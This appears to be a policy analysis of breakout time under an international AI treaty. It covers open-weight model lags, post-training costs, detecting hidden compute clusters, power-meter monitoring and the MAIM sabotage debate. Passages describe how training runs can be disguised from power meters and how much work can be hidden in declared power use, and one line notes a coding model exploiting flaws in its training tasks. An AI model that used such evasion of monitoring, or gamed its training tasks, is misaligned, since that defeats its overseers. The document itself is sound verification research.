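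People disagree about how much today's open models owe to distillation. The Chinese commentator 佘 (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, reports that American security agencies, Anthropic and OpenAI all took steps against it this autumn, while Moonshot credits the success of its Kimi K3 model to original design changes. 佘 points out that K3.1 Pro improved on K3 even though the American companies had strengthened their defences. This is some evidence that Chinese models don't rely entirely on copying, but Moonshot could have collected the American models' answers before the defences were strengthened, and the defences may not work very well. Either way, distillation would be of limited help to a covert project meant to go beyond the frontier.

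### How far behind the open models are

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) uses an index that the testing company Artificial Analysis designed to compare models over time. For each open model, he finds when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The gap had been 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it will keep growing until someone releases a better open model. The best American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

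The lag is longer in cybersecurity. In October, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry's analysis for Epoch AI, found that the leading open model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had estimated a lag of four to seven months for the previous version, GLM-5.2. On short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from February, but on longer exercises it matched only one from the previous November. For earlier open models, the institute had measured a gap of six to ten months.

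The measured lag in general ability also depends on the test. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months in the first part of 2026. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months on benchmarks with public questions, but eight to ten months on those with private ones. Open models may have been trained on more material that resembles the public tests. If so, a violator could download a model that is weaker than its scores suggest.

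All these figures compare models that the public can use. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the gap between a downloaded model and a leading developer's private model could be wider.

A lag in months measures how recently the leading companies, with their own chips and staff, were at the same level, not how long a violator would need to train. The trends already described allow a rough conversion. If training computation grows fivefold a year and better methods triple what each operation achieves, effective computation grows by a factor of 15 a year, or about 2 in three months and 4.3 in six and a half. Suppose the reference run would produce a model as good as today's best closed one. A violator that started from an open model three months behind would have half the work left, or 73 days. If it started from one six and a half months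 behind, it would have 77 percent left, or 112 days.

This conversion wrongly treats all training as interchangeable, but it suggests that a 10 percent gap is small. At the industry's recent pace, that gap is about two weeks of progress. A violator who started from a downloaded model would finish in 15 days only if post-training could close the gap with far fewer operations than the trends imply.

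### What post-training costs

*Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) describes Moonshot's latest model as a post-trained version of Kimi K3, which came out in July. By Raschka's measure, K3 was 95 days behind closed models at release, so it matched one from around April. K3.1 Pro matched one from about the beginning of September. Moonshot therefore covered roughly four or five months of frontier progress in about three months, without training a new base model. It isn't clear how much computation this took. According to Maier, Moonshot said only that it had used substantially more reinforcement learning than before, across hundreds of kinds of task.

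Cursor, an American company that makes programming software, has published more about a product that it built on another developer's open model. Its Composer 2, released in March 2026, started from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that the company first continued pretraining, mostly on computer code, and then used reinforcement learning on realistic programming tasks. Cursor ran both models through the same tests:

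| Test | Kimi K2.5 | Composer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| CursorBench (tasks from Cursor's own engineers) | 36.0 | 61.3 |
| Terminal-Bench (work at a computer's command line) | 47.3 | 61.7 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual (repairs to public software) | 65.1 | 73.7 |

The improvement was largest on the tasks most similar to the training. There may have been almost no improvement on SWE-bench Multilingual, because Moonshot reports that K2.5 already scored 73.0 on it.

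Cursor needed a lot of computation to get these results. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) cites an employee who said that roughly a quarter of the pretraining came from the base model and Cursor did the rest. Cursor's next version, Composer 2.5, started from the same checkpoint. According to Cursor's *Composer* page, 85 percent of the total computation went into additional training, so the checkpoint saved only 15 percent. If a violator needed the same proportion of additional training, the reference run would still take 124 days.

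Cursor was competing for customers and had good reason to keep training, so a violator that would settle for a less polished model would probably need less time. Companies also seem unwilling to keep building on an old base model indefinitely. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* announced that the next, much larger model would be trained from scratch with ten times the total computation.

Smaller studies suggest that the first gains take little compute. In the 2025 study *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, performance rose almost in a straight line for about the first 1,500 chip-hours, then gradually more slowly. The basic training recipe became unstable after about 3,500 chip-hours. Individual improvements kept it working for 5,000 to 7,000 chip-hours, and combining the best ones kept it working longer. If the chips were as fast as H100s, 7,000 chip-hours would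 take a cluster of 16 chips 18 days and the reference cluster about four minutes.

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) fitted two curves to its results, one that eventually levels off and one that keeps rising in proportion to the logarithm of the computation. Both fitted well, so the results do not show where the gains would end. The training also carried over poorly from one subject to another. After reinforcement learning on mathematics, the curve that levels off reached its midpoint at about 4,200 chip-hours on a mathematics test, but would take more than a million chip-hours to reach it on a programming test. A violator would therefore need to train on tasks close to the ability it wanted.

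Commercial runs are far larger. Reflection AI's four weeks of reinforcement learning on about 10,500 chips used about 7 million chip-hours, a thousand times as many as the longest-lasting single improvement in the 2025 study. Those chips are probably a little over twice as fast as H100s, so the reference cluster could do the same work in about a week, provided the attempts at each task didn't take too long.

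The violator would also need suitable tasks and an automatic way to score the attempts. Cursor ran hundreds of thousands of simulated computers at a time for this purpose. It created 25 times as many artificial tasks for Composer 2.5 as for Composer 2, because the model had begun to solve most of the old ones. The model learned to exploit flaws in some of the new tasks, and engineers had to find those flaws. Programming suits this kind of training because a computer can run the code and check whether it works, while a weapon design is harder to check.

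### New abilities or better use of old ones

How much a checkpoint saves depends on whether post-training can give a model new abilities. Many researchers think that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model better at choosing answers it could already find. To test this, they let a model attempt each problem many times and count the problem as solved if any attempt succeeds. If the original model solves as many problems this way as the trained one, training has made the model more reliable without extending what it can do.

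The *Composer 2 Technical Report* describes this view and presents evidence against it. During Cursor's reinforcement learning, the model's average result and its best result from several attempts both improved. Cursor concludes that the training extended the range of problems the model could solve. But Cursor is assessing its own product, and the earlier version might have found the same solutions if given more attempts.

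Cursor's other results show that the base model still matters a great deal. In an experiment on a smaller model, the team continued pretraining for different lengths of time and then applied the same reinforcement learning to each version. Versions that predicted text better after the extra pretraining also performed better after reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning may add something new, but it seems to work best on a model already trained on the subject.

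If post-training mostly draws out existing abilities, a violator with a weak open model would have to do much more pretraining, and other governments would regain months of warning. If post-training can create new abilities, almost any good open model might be a few weeks from becoming dangerous.

Even the more reassuring answer leaves a serious risk, because long tasks depend heavily on reliability. A model that gets each step right 99 percent of the time completes a 100-step task in 37 percent of attempts. At 99.9 percent per step, it completes 90 percent of them. Post-training that only improved reliability could therefore turn an agent that occasionally succeeds into a dependable one. Sometimes the violator would not need the training. If a model solves a problem once in a hundred attempts, 300 attempts give a 95 percent chance of at least one success, which is enough if the user can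 recognise it.

A cautious government would therefore assume that post-training can quickly make existing models good at anything they already do occasionally. It could expect a covert project to need months of training only for abilities that no available model shows at all, and even then it might be wrong.

### MIRI's limit on post-training

MIRI's draft treaty bans post-training above 10^23 operations on models that predate the treaty. A cluster of 16 H100s, the largest that could stay unregistered, would take about 73 days to reach that limit at full utilisation and six months at 40 percent. But 1,000 hidden H100s would take only three days at 40 percent, and the reference cluster would take 42 minutes. The ban therefore does little to slow a state that already has a substantial hidden cluster.

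A limit of 10^23 operations separates small projects from commercial ones fairly well. At 40 percent utilisation, that many operations take about 70,000 H100-hours, ten times the 7,000 that the best single improvement in the 2025 study took. Reflection AI's reinforcement learning would have used more than 50 times the limit, even if its chips had averaged only 10 percent utilisation. Composer 2.5, which Cursor built from Kimi K2.5, probably would have too. Kimi K2.5 uses 32 billion weights at a time, so pretraining it on even 5 trillion tokens would have taken about 10^24 operations. If that was 15 percent of Composer 2.5's total, Cursor added more than 5 × 10^24.

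The six-month figure also applies only to models that fit on 16 chips. According to Maier, Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights. Even at half a byte each, they would take 1,400 gigabytes, more than the 1,280 that 16 H100s can hold, and training normally needs several times as much memory as the weights. Engineers can save memory by training only a small set of added weights, but the strongest open models still wouldn't fit on 16 chips. A violator trying to stay below the registration limit would have to start from a smaller and probably weaker model.

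Reinforcement learning is hard for inspectors to detect because most of the computation goes into running the model to produce attempts at tasks, which looks much like ordinary use. The chips that produce the attempts can also be far from the ones that update the weights. Cursor's partner produced attempts on clusters in the United States and Europe that had no direct connection to the training cluster. After each update, every site downloaded the changes to the trillion-weight model, which were only a few gigabytes.

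A violator might even try to produce the attempts in declared data centres and hide only the smaller cluster that changed the weights. A treaty would need to count both kinds of work towards the limit. Inspectors could also check that declared chips were running only approved weights, which would be useful because reinforcement learning works best when the attempts come from a recent version of the model.

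### When the model is already dangerous

If a violator already has a model that is dangerous without further training, f is zero and training adds no warning. Other governments then have only the time between the first sign of the project and when the violator has a cluster that can run the model.

The cluster could be very small. Holding Kimi K3.1 Pro at half a byte per weight would take about 18 H100s, two more than MIRI's limit for an unregistered cluster. Kimi K2.5, with 1.04 trillion weights, would fit within the limit at one byte per weight. A state could install that many chips in a few days, and it might already own them.

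One copy of a model is not always enough to do great harm, however. Someone who wanted help with a single cyberattack might need only one, but a government that wanted AI systems to take over its AI research might need many thousands running at once. Limits on chips could still delay the second danger. Governments would have to estimate how many copies would be dangerous and how long the violator would need to gather the chips to run them, which is a different calculation from estimating the length of a training run.

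Open models can already do some harm without a frontier-scale training run. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page summarises an October 2026 report in which GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes. It did this for six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. This is far less serious than the kind of catastrophe MIRI's treaty is meant to prevent, but training no longer adds any warning time for harm of this sort.

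Scher and colleagues give this problem as a reason to halt training early. Once a model could cause a catastrophe just by running, a treaty would have to control how people used AI as well as how they trained it, and they expect controls on use to be more invasive. They say the same about a model that could do much of AI research, because it might find more efficient methods that made up for the limits on chips. Their draft treaty focuses on preventing training, so it would need substantial changes if either kind of model already existed.

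### Destroying the strongest weights

The September 2026 proposal would go further and destroy the weights of some existing models. Its author suggests deleting at least OpenAI's GPT-6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5.1, arguing that they could greatly speed up the research needed to reach a dangerous model. This is feasible in principle because customers send requests to these models without ever receiving the weights. If the companies deleted every copy, everyone would have to start again from the best open model, and competitors could no longer distil the deleted models.

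Deletion would restore some of the training time that a checkpoint removes. Suppose a state kept a model that left only 10 percent of the reference run to do, which would take 15 days. If it had to start from an open model three months further behind, the earlier conversion implies that 55 percent would remain, or 80 days. Other governments would gain 65 days. The author also sees deletion as a partial alternative to tighter chip limits, and guesses that a pause allowing GPT-6 might have the same breakout time as one allowing only the older Fable 5.0 but twice as many chips.

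Deleting closed models helps less as open models catch up. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that Moonshot's model scored 55 on Artificial Analysis's general index, ahead of both GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 at 53. The Moonshot model's weights have been public since November. Deleting those two closed models would now do little to lower the general ability a violator could start from, although it might still help in cybersecurity, where open models lag further behind. To regain the full benefit, governments would have to delete stronger models as well and stop developers from publishing new weights.

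Nobody could be sure that deletion had worked. Companies keep backups and checkpoints, an employee could copy the file, and a foreign intelligence service might already have it. Inspectors can watch a company erase the copies it declares, but they can't search every hard drive in the world. In the example above, a state that secretly kept a model the others had destroyed would be 15 days from finishing the reference run, while an honest rival would be 80 days away.

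Deletion would also take away models people find useful, which is one reason MIRI's draft leaves existing models alone. Governments and the public would find this easier to accept, but a violator could then start from the best model it had when the treaty took effect.

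## Detecting and stopping a covert run before it finishes

Training time helps other governments only if they find the site and stop the run before it ends. They can look for signs of construction. Epoch AI uses satellite images to date when land was cleared and roofs were completed, and estimates a data centre's power from its cooling units and the number of fans on each. But these signs stop changing once construction ends, and if the site was ready before an agreement took effect, nobody may have been watching for them.

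### Signs of a running site

Electricity use is the hardest sign to avoid. A cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts (MW), so the reference cluster of 100,000 would draw about 100 MW day and night for 146 days, whereas demand in most commercial buildings rises and falls over the day. The load would appear in a utility's records unless the violator generated its own electricity, which would require fuel. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, estimates that 10,000 advanced chips running on diesel would need about one tank truck a day. At that rate, the reference run would take nearly 1,500 deliveries, while an idle site would need almost none.

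Nearly all of that electricity turns into heat. SatVu (2025), which sells thermal satellite images, released one of a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas, that shows activity in the mine's cooling systems and substations. In *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion*, the company offers investors a way to tell when a finished data centre starts running. A government would want to know the same thing about a suspicious building. However, SatVu is advertising its product, and the Rockdale mine operates openly and is one of the largest of its kind in the United States.

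A run also needs people. Large clusters break down often, and somebody has to replace the faulty parts and order new ones. Technicians, guards and researchers all know something about the project, and every extra month gives them another chance to talk.

Network traffic is less useful. The chips exchange enormous amounts of data, but almost entirely inside the site. *How to Catch a GPU*, by Koopmanschap and Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory, describes the traffic in and out as modest and irregular, and at best a weak sign. It also considers sensors that pick up vibration, noise or electromagnetic emissions. These could help confirm that an underground site is running, but somebody has to place them nearby, so they are of little use until a government suspects the location.

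None of these signs shows what the chips are computing. A bitcoin mine also gives off heat and draws steady power. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an official count of 137 of them in the United States, some with capacities of up to 500 MW. This would be less of a problem under MIRI's draft treaty, because inspectors would only have to establish that the building contained an unregistered cluster.

### How small a site others can find

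As a site gets smaller, it looks more like an ordinary building:

| H100-equivalents | Power | Typical cooling | What looks similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Few buildings of the same size |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets, offices |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Common air-conditioning units | Millions of commercial buildings |

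A cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents fits into about 2,000 square metres, and cooling towers are unusual on a building that small. Only 3 percent of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have one, compared with 43 percent of larger buildings. From this and similar evidence, Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that others could mostly detect a cluster of about 10,000 if its owner did nothing to conceal it, and that detection becomes much harder for smaller clusters.

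They draw the line at 10 MW largely because of one test of a classifier, a program that tries to recognise data centres in satellite images. The classifier found every site above 10 MW but missed all four smaller sites in the sample, which had capacities between 0.5 and 3.2 MW. Four cases are little evidence of how quickly detection gets worse as sites get smaller. A classifier that recognised half of all small sites would still miss four in a row about one time in 16. The test also included nothing between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the true limit could be well below 10 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

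Concealment increases the size of cluster that could go undetected. They think nobody can rule out clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if the owner is actively hiding the site, although hiding 100,000 would be difficult. They also say it is very uncertain how much a determined owner could hide. The reference cluster is at the top of that range, so neither governments nor the violator can be confident about whether it would be found.

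Public researchers miss a great deal even when nobody is hiding. Epoch AI's catalogue covers sites with about 15 percent of the world's AI chips, though Epoch AI looked only for large sites. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI's warning that some sites are too obscure to turn up in news or databases, and that many data centres below 100 MW could add up to a significant amount of computing power. Even when Epoch AI knows a site well, it may not know who is using it. Intelligence agencies also have informants, intercepted messages and better satellites, but how much more they would find is secret.

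Combining methods helps, because a building that looks ordinary may still draw an unusually large amount of power. Satellites can photograph any country without permission, but flying aircraft over it and examining its utilities' records require its cooperation, which a cheating government could refuse.

### Watching the sites that governments know about

At declared data centres, inspectors know where the chips are and can install instruments, but they have to work out whether an operator who claims to be running existing models is secretly training a new one.

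*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) proposes using a power meter to detect a training run while it is under way. In each training step, the chips draw more power while they calculate and less while they exchange results. A large run therefore makes the whole site's power rise and fall about once a second. This rhythm drifts when parts overheat or slow down, so the researchers track it with a method borrowed from sonar and searches for gravitational waves. In their simulations, five minutes of readings were enough to detect at least 96 percent of undisguised runs, with a false alarm in 1 percent of checks.

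They then simulated eight kinds of disguise, most of which barely worked. The strongest hid training in up to 73 percent of five-minute checks. Over a full day, though, the meter caught 87 percent of these runs, with false alarms at about one honest site in a thousand. In experiments with a small model, the disguise also increased the computation needed to reach the same result by 93 percent, or 81 percent after careful tuning. If the 93 percent increase applied to the reference run, it would take 282 days instead of 146. A meter could therefore add months of warning even if it failed to catch the run.

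The power data were simulated, and nobody has yet tried the method on a real data centre. The method relies on a rhythm in power use, and some lawful computing has a similar rhythm. The study also left out some ways of evading a meter.

This approach does not work for unknown sites, because the inspectors need their own tamper-proof meter on the site's power supply. Averaging power readings over longer periods also hides the rhythm. When the simulated meter averaged over a full second instead of half a second, detection fell from 94 to 32 percent. Billing records, which total electricity use over minutes or hours, would not show the rhythm at all.

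In November, *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) found that total electricity use puts only a weak limit on how much computation a declared site could have done, because the energy needed for an operation depends on the number format, the data and the chip's settings. On the chips tested, an operator could hide extra work equal to at least 41 percent of the machine's capacity. Under the strictest additional conditions considered, the amount that inspectors could not rule out fell to 5.9 percent. Even that would be enough to finish the reference run in about 99 days at a declared site with a million H100s, so inspectors at very large sites would need other checks as well.

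### The chance of finding a project in time

A simple model shows how the length of a run affects the odds for a hidden site. Assume that other governments are equally likely to find the project at any moment, at a rate of h per month. The chance that they have found it by month t is

*1 − e^(−ht)*

Nobody has measured h for a covert AI project. For illustration, suppose h is 0.15, which means a 14 percent chance of discovery in any one month. Suppose also that assembly takes six months and other governments need two months to respond.

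A five-month run, about as long as the reference run, finishes at the end of month 11. Others must find the project by the end of month 9, and the chance that they do is 74 percent. A two-week run finishes halfway through month 7, which leaves them only four and a half months to find it, and the chance is 49 percent. The table changes one assumption at a time:

| Assumption | Found in time, five-month run | Found in time, two-week run |
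|---|---|---|
| As above | 74 percent | 49 percent |
| Rate falls to 0.05 once training starts | 65 percent | 49 percent |
| Nobody can detect training at all | 59 percent | 49 percent |
| Half of projects have a rate of 0.30, the rest are never found | 47 percent | 37 percent |
| Response takes four months | 65 percent | 31 percent |
| Response takes six months | 53 percent | 7 percent |

Even if nobody can detect the training run, its longer duration raises the chance of stopping it before it finishes from 49 to 59 percent, because governments have more time to act on what they found in the last months of assembly. A government that expects to miss the training still has a reason to count some of the training time as warning, provided that it has a fair chance of noticing the construction.

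The fourth row addresses a weakness in the formula, which treats each month as an independent chance of detection. A satellite analyst who mistook a building for a warehouse in March will probably do so again in April, and staff who kept quiet during construction may well keep quiet during training. If half of all projects are hidden too well for anyone to find, a longer run helps only against the other half. The advantage of the five-month run then shrinks from 25 percentage points to 10, and the chance of detection stays at or below 50 percent however long the run lasts.

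The power-meter simulations show the same pattern. Against the strongest disguise, the meter detected 44 percent of runs within an hour. If every later hour had offered the same independent chance of detection, only about one run in a million would have gone undetected for a full day. In fact 13 percent did, and Kimpson and colleagues calculate that nearly all of those would never have been caught by the test. A hidden site probably offers more new chances of detection, since machines break, deliveries arrive and people leave their jobs. But governments should still expect later months to add less to the chance of detection than earlier ones.

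The comparison between five months and two weeks also assumes that both projects are equally easy to find. That is reasonable if the shorter run starts from a nearly finished checkpoint. But if it is short because the violator has a million chips, the site would draw about 1,000 MW and others would be much more likely to notice it. At a rate of 0.30 a month, the two-week run would also have a 74 percent chance of discovery in time. Saving time by adding chips therefore makes a project easier to find, unlike saving time with a better checkpoint or training method.

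### How long a response takes

The two months allowed for a response are as much of a guess as the detection rate. Koopmanschap and Barten do not say what should happen after detection. Some of the time would go to checking the evidence, since a hot building with a large power supply might be a bitcoin mine. Officials would then have to decide whom to tell, and whether sharing the evidence would expose an informant.

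An inspection could settle the matter quickly if the accused state allowed it. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?* argues that anyone inside a large data centre could see what it was and that inspectors could recognise specialised AI chips. A refusal would be suspicious, but it would not stop the run. If training had only a month left, the violator would have good reason to agree to talks and then spend weeks arguing about the terms of a visit.

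Sanctions are even slower. An embargo on AI chips does little to a violator that already has the chips it needs, although a shortage of spare parts might slow the cluster down. Trade penalties could persuade a government to give up, but they seldom hurt enough within a few weeks. Sanctions are more useful while the cluster is being assembled, or against a project that has to keep expanding.

Governments can carry out cyberattacks and military strikes faster if they have prepared them. Agencies may need a long time to find a way into a particular site's systems, and they can't start until they know where the site is. Governments can at least agree beforehand on what evidence would justify each step and who would decide. If such preparation cut the response from four months to two, the chance of responding to the two-week run in time would rise from 31 to 49 percent.

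### Deterrence by sabotage

The fullest public debate about stopping a rival's project concerns a proposal in *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. They argue that no major power would stand by while a rival acquired overwhelmingly powerful AI or risked losing control of it. States would disable the project first, and the expectation of sabotage would discourage anyone from starting one. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The sabotage would escalate from covert interference to open cyberattacks, then to physical attacks on data centres and finally to wider hostilities.

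MAIM could operate without a treaty, but it depends on timing in the same way. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says MAIM requires countries to be able to detect and respond to dangerous development faster than any one of them can break out. The paper suggests improving this margin through better monitoring and less AI infrastructure. In the model above, better monitoring raises h, and a smaller stock of chips lengthens the run.

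Several critics doubt that rivals would see a project in time. Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that chips and data centres are an unreliable guide to progress, because a new algorithm may matter more and is harder to observe. He points to the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which surprised senior American officials in January 2025. He worries that American analysts might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, take it for a bid for superintelligence and start a conflict, or that they might miss a real breakthrough. Since missing one could be disastrous, a frightened government might attack on weak evidence, and its rival, expecting this, might attack first. An essay from West Point's Modern War Institute also questions whether great powers will recognise the critical threshold before a competitor crosses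 it.

The DeepSeek case is evidence about judging a model's ability rather than finding a site, because DeepSeek was a known company that published its work. Under a treaty that limits clusters, governments could act without first judging how good a hidden model was. That removes part of Arnold's objection, but not the part about finding the project.

Hendrycks has suggested that states should act when a rival sets thousands of AI systems to work on fully automated AI research, which he and his co-authors call an intelligence recursion. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) considers this about as late as anyone could react, since the same systems might have been doing acceptable programming work the day before. It also considers the plan circular, because states are supposed to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, but without inspections they may not know when to carry out the threat.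 MIRI would rather set the limit at chip production or the concentration of chips in data centres, which others can check much earlier.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that most projections allow months to years between the start of automated research and superintelligence, which would leave rivals plenty of time to disrupt it. They add that frontier data centres are too large and hot to put underground easily, and that poor visibility would make any race for superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They also argue that deterrence doesn't need an exact limit. American generals have said they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and no rival has tested how destructive that attack would have to be.

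An AI research effort has to train each improved model, but training may not always take the months that Hendrycks and Khoja rely on. A run of the reference size takes five months on 100,000 chips but only two weeks on the million chips of a leading commercial site, and better methods could shorten both. Their argument about size applies best to those huge commercial sites and is least convincing for a concealed cluster of 100,000 chips or fewer. A covert project is therefore likely to be hard to find but slow enough to stop, whereas an open one might finish before anyone could stop it, even though it is easy to find.

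A government also has to be willing to carry out its threat. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, point out that AI progress is gradual, so there may never be a moment that clearly justifies an attack. The attacker would also risk retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, so a state that hacked an American AI project might be risking nuclear war. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, which would be dangerously unstable. A secret project that expected sabotage would probably be among the best protected.

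Some analysts would prefer not to depend on stopping a rival in time. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes mutual restraint and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also emphasise resilience. A country that could withstand a rival's temporary lead would have less reason to panic over a late discovery. But resilience does less to address the fear behind MIRI's treaty that nobody could control the finished model.

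### Why stopping late may fail

Even an attack that works may only delay the project. MIRI notes that developers monitor a model closely during pretraining, so they would probably notice interference and go back to the last good checkpoint. Damaging the hardware remotely is also difficult. The Stuxnet worm, which attacked Iran's enrichment programme, probably affected only about 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the simulated crises that MIRI's analyst had seen, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects, but this only slowed the projects down.

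A delay can still be valuable. If sabotage sets a run back by a month, other governments have another month for inspections or negotiations. But they can't assume that the first successful attack has stopped the run for good.

Wildeford and Delaney warn that a violator could move training to another site after a strike. How much this would help depends on when the strike came and how many chips the violator had left. If others destroyed the reference cluster on day 30 and the violator had a second cluster with 10,000 chips, the violator would need more than three years to finish training from the latest checkpoint. If they destroyed it on day 120, the violator would need less than nine months, or only 26 days if the second cluster were as large as the first.

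The checkpoint is easy to save because it would fit on a few hard drives, even with the additional data needed to resume training exactly where it stopped. Engineers routinely copy checkpoints in case of breakdowns, and outsiders have no way to count the copies. Inspectors inside the building could look for backups and question the staff, but after a missile strike, nobody outside would know whether a copy had survived.

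Late in a run, a copied checkpoint may be dangerous without further training. About 50 H100s could hold the reference model in memory at two bytes per weight, and Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis suggests that a site that small would be very hard to find. The deadline for stopping the run is therefore the day a checkpoint becomes dangerous. If that happened halfway through the five-month run, the chance of finding the project in time would fall from 74 to 62 percent.

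Governments would therefore do best to act early in the run, when their evidence is likely to be weakest. They can demand an inspection sooner than they can strike, because a demand needs less proof and does less harm if the suspicion is wrong.

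## Estimates for a whole covert programme

A violator that knows exactly what to train needs only one training run. It might, for example, be copying somebody else's model with the same methods and data. If it wants a model more capable than any that exists, it has no proven method to copy, so its researchers have to run experiments and train a series of models, finding out where each one falls short. They will also want each model to help them design the next. Such a programme can take years even if the cluster could finish any single run in weeks.

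Suppose that the reference cluster has to train three models in succession, each with three times as much computation as the one before. The first takes 146 days, the second 438 and the third 1,314, a total of 5.2 years. If experiments take up as much cluster time as training, the programme takes more than ten years. But if the team's methods become three times as efficient from one model to the next, each run takes 146 days and the whole programme, including experiments, takes 2.4 years. The numbers are invented, but they suggest that the pace of research affects the length of a programme far more than the length of a single run, because the team settles a run's methods at the start.

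### How many chips a state could hide

The most detailed public estimate of a covert programme comes from the AI Futures Project, which released *AI 2040* in July 2026. *AI 2040* presents the group's proposal, Plan A, as a story in which the United States and China make a deal in 2029 and delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Its six authors recommend the plan but do not expect events to go this way. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, is a former OpenAI researcher. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance read the group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*.

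A supplement on covert projects considers a Chinese effort that starts diverting chips one year before the deal. It estimates that if China hides its chips competently and the United States enforces the plan competently, China could obtain between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing power without giving the Americans unambiguous evidence of a violation. The supplement puts the chance that the true share lies within this range at 80 percent.

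Other figures from the same group look inconsistent with this one, partly because they measure different things. The 98.5 percent in *Introducing Plan A* is the share of existing chips that the two governments could track down. The remaining 1.5 percent would include chips unrelated to a covert project. For a Chinese project, one of the designers gives a median of roughly 0.5 percent. A commenter on the plan put the median at 1.5 million H100-equivalents, and one of the authors replied that this was before allowing for the chance of detection. In the scenario, the covert project has about 500,000 of the roughly 200 million worldwide at the start of 2029, or 0.25 percent, which is within the range but below the median.

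The two medians match if the world has 300 million chips, but not if it has 200 million, because 1.5 million would then be 0.75 percent of the total. The dates may explain the difference, since the estimate applies to the start of the deal, some time after the start of the year. If the stock grew from today's 20 million to 200 million in two years, it would reach 300 million four or five months later at the same rate.

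The same share gives a violator more chips each year:

| Share of the world stock | H100-equivalents today | Reference run | H100-equivalents in early 2029 | Reference run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percent | 20,000 | 2 years | 200,000 | 73 days |
| 0.5 percent | 100,000 | 146 days | 1 million | 15 days |
| 1.4 percent | 280,000 | 52 days | 2.8 million | 5 days |

The columns for today are a rough guide, because the supplement's estimate assumes Plan A's enforcement, which doesn't exist yet. Even so, based on these columns, the reference cluster looks like a reasonable guess for a covert project now, but much too small for one in 2029.

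Chip smuggling into China is the closest thing to a real test. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers brought in more than 450,000 advanced chips in 2024 and 2025. That is over 2 percent of today's world stock, which is above the supplement's range. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports that restricted Nvidia chips with a total power of more than 1.5 gigawatts ended up in China. That would be about 1.5 million H100-equivalents at one kilowatt each. Grunewald thinks that smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies use remotely probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power (*What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, 2026).

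Hiding chips from Plan A's inspectors should be harder than getting them past export controls. Outsiders also detected the smuggling well enough to estimate how many chips were moved, and a covert project would have to collect its share from whoever holds them now. Still, inspectors could know that a country has a million undeclared chips without knowing which buildings they are in. The supplement gives China one year to prepare, while smugglers have already had several. A government that left its smuggled chips out of its declaration could start near the top of the range or above it, unless the other side had good enough trade data to challenge the count.

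### Why the scenario allows more than a decade

With 500,000 chips, the covert project in the AI Futures Project's scenario could finish the reference run in 29 days. But a commenter in an online discussion of the scenario noted that, in the branch where China cheats, the project seems to need until about 2043 to match top human experts and until about 2044 to reach superintelligence. The commenter asked why the project should take more than ten years to do work that racing companies would have finished in one.

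One of the scenario's authors did not dispute the dates, but replied that computing power is a key driver of progress and the project has very little of it. At the start of 2029, about half of the world's 200 million H100-equivalents were going to AI research and development, so the project has roughly one two-hundredth of the computing power the whole field was using then.

If progress were strictly proportional to computing power, the project would take 200 years to do a year's work. The scenario's dates imply about 14 years, so a 200-fold cut in chips slows the work only about 14-fold, close to the square root of 200. The scenario's own model is more complicated, but the square root roughly shows how much the result depends on the number of hidden chips. By this rule, a project with 1.5 million chips would need about 8 years, one with 2.8 million about 6, and one with 200,000 about 22.

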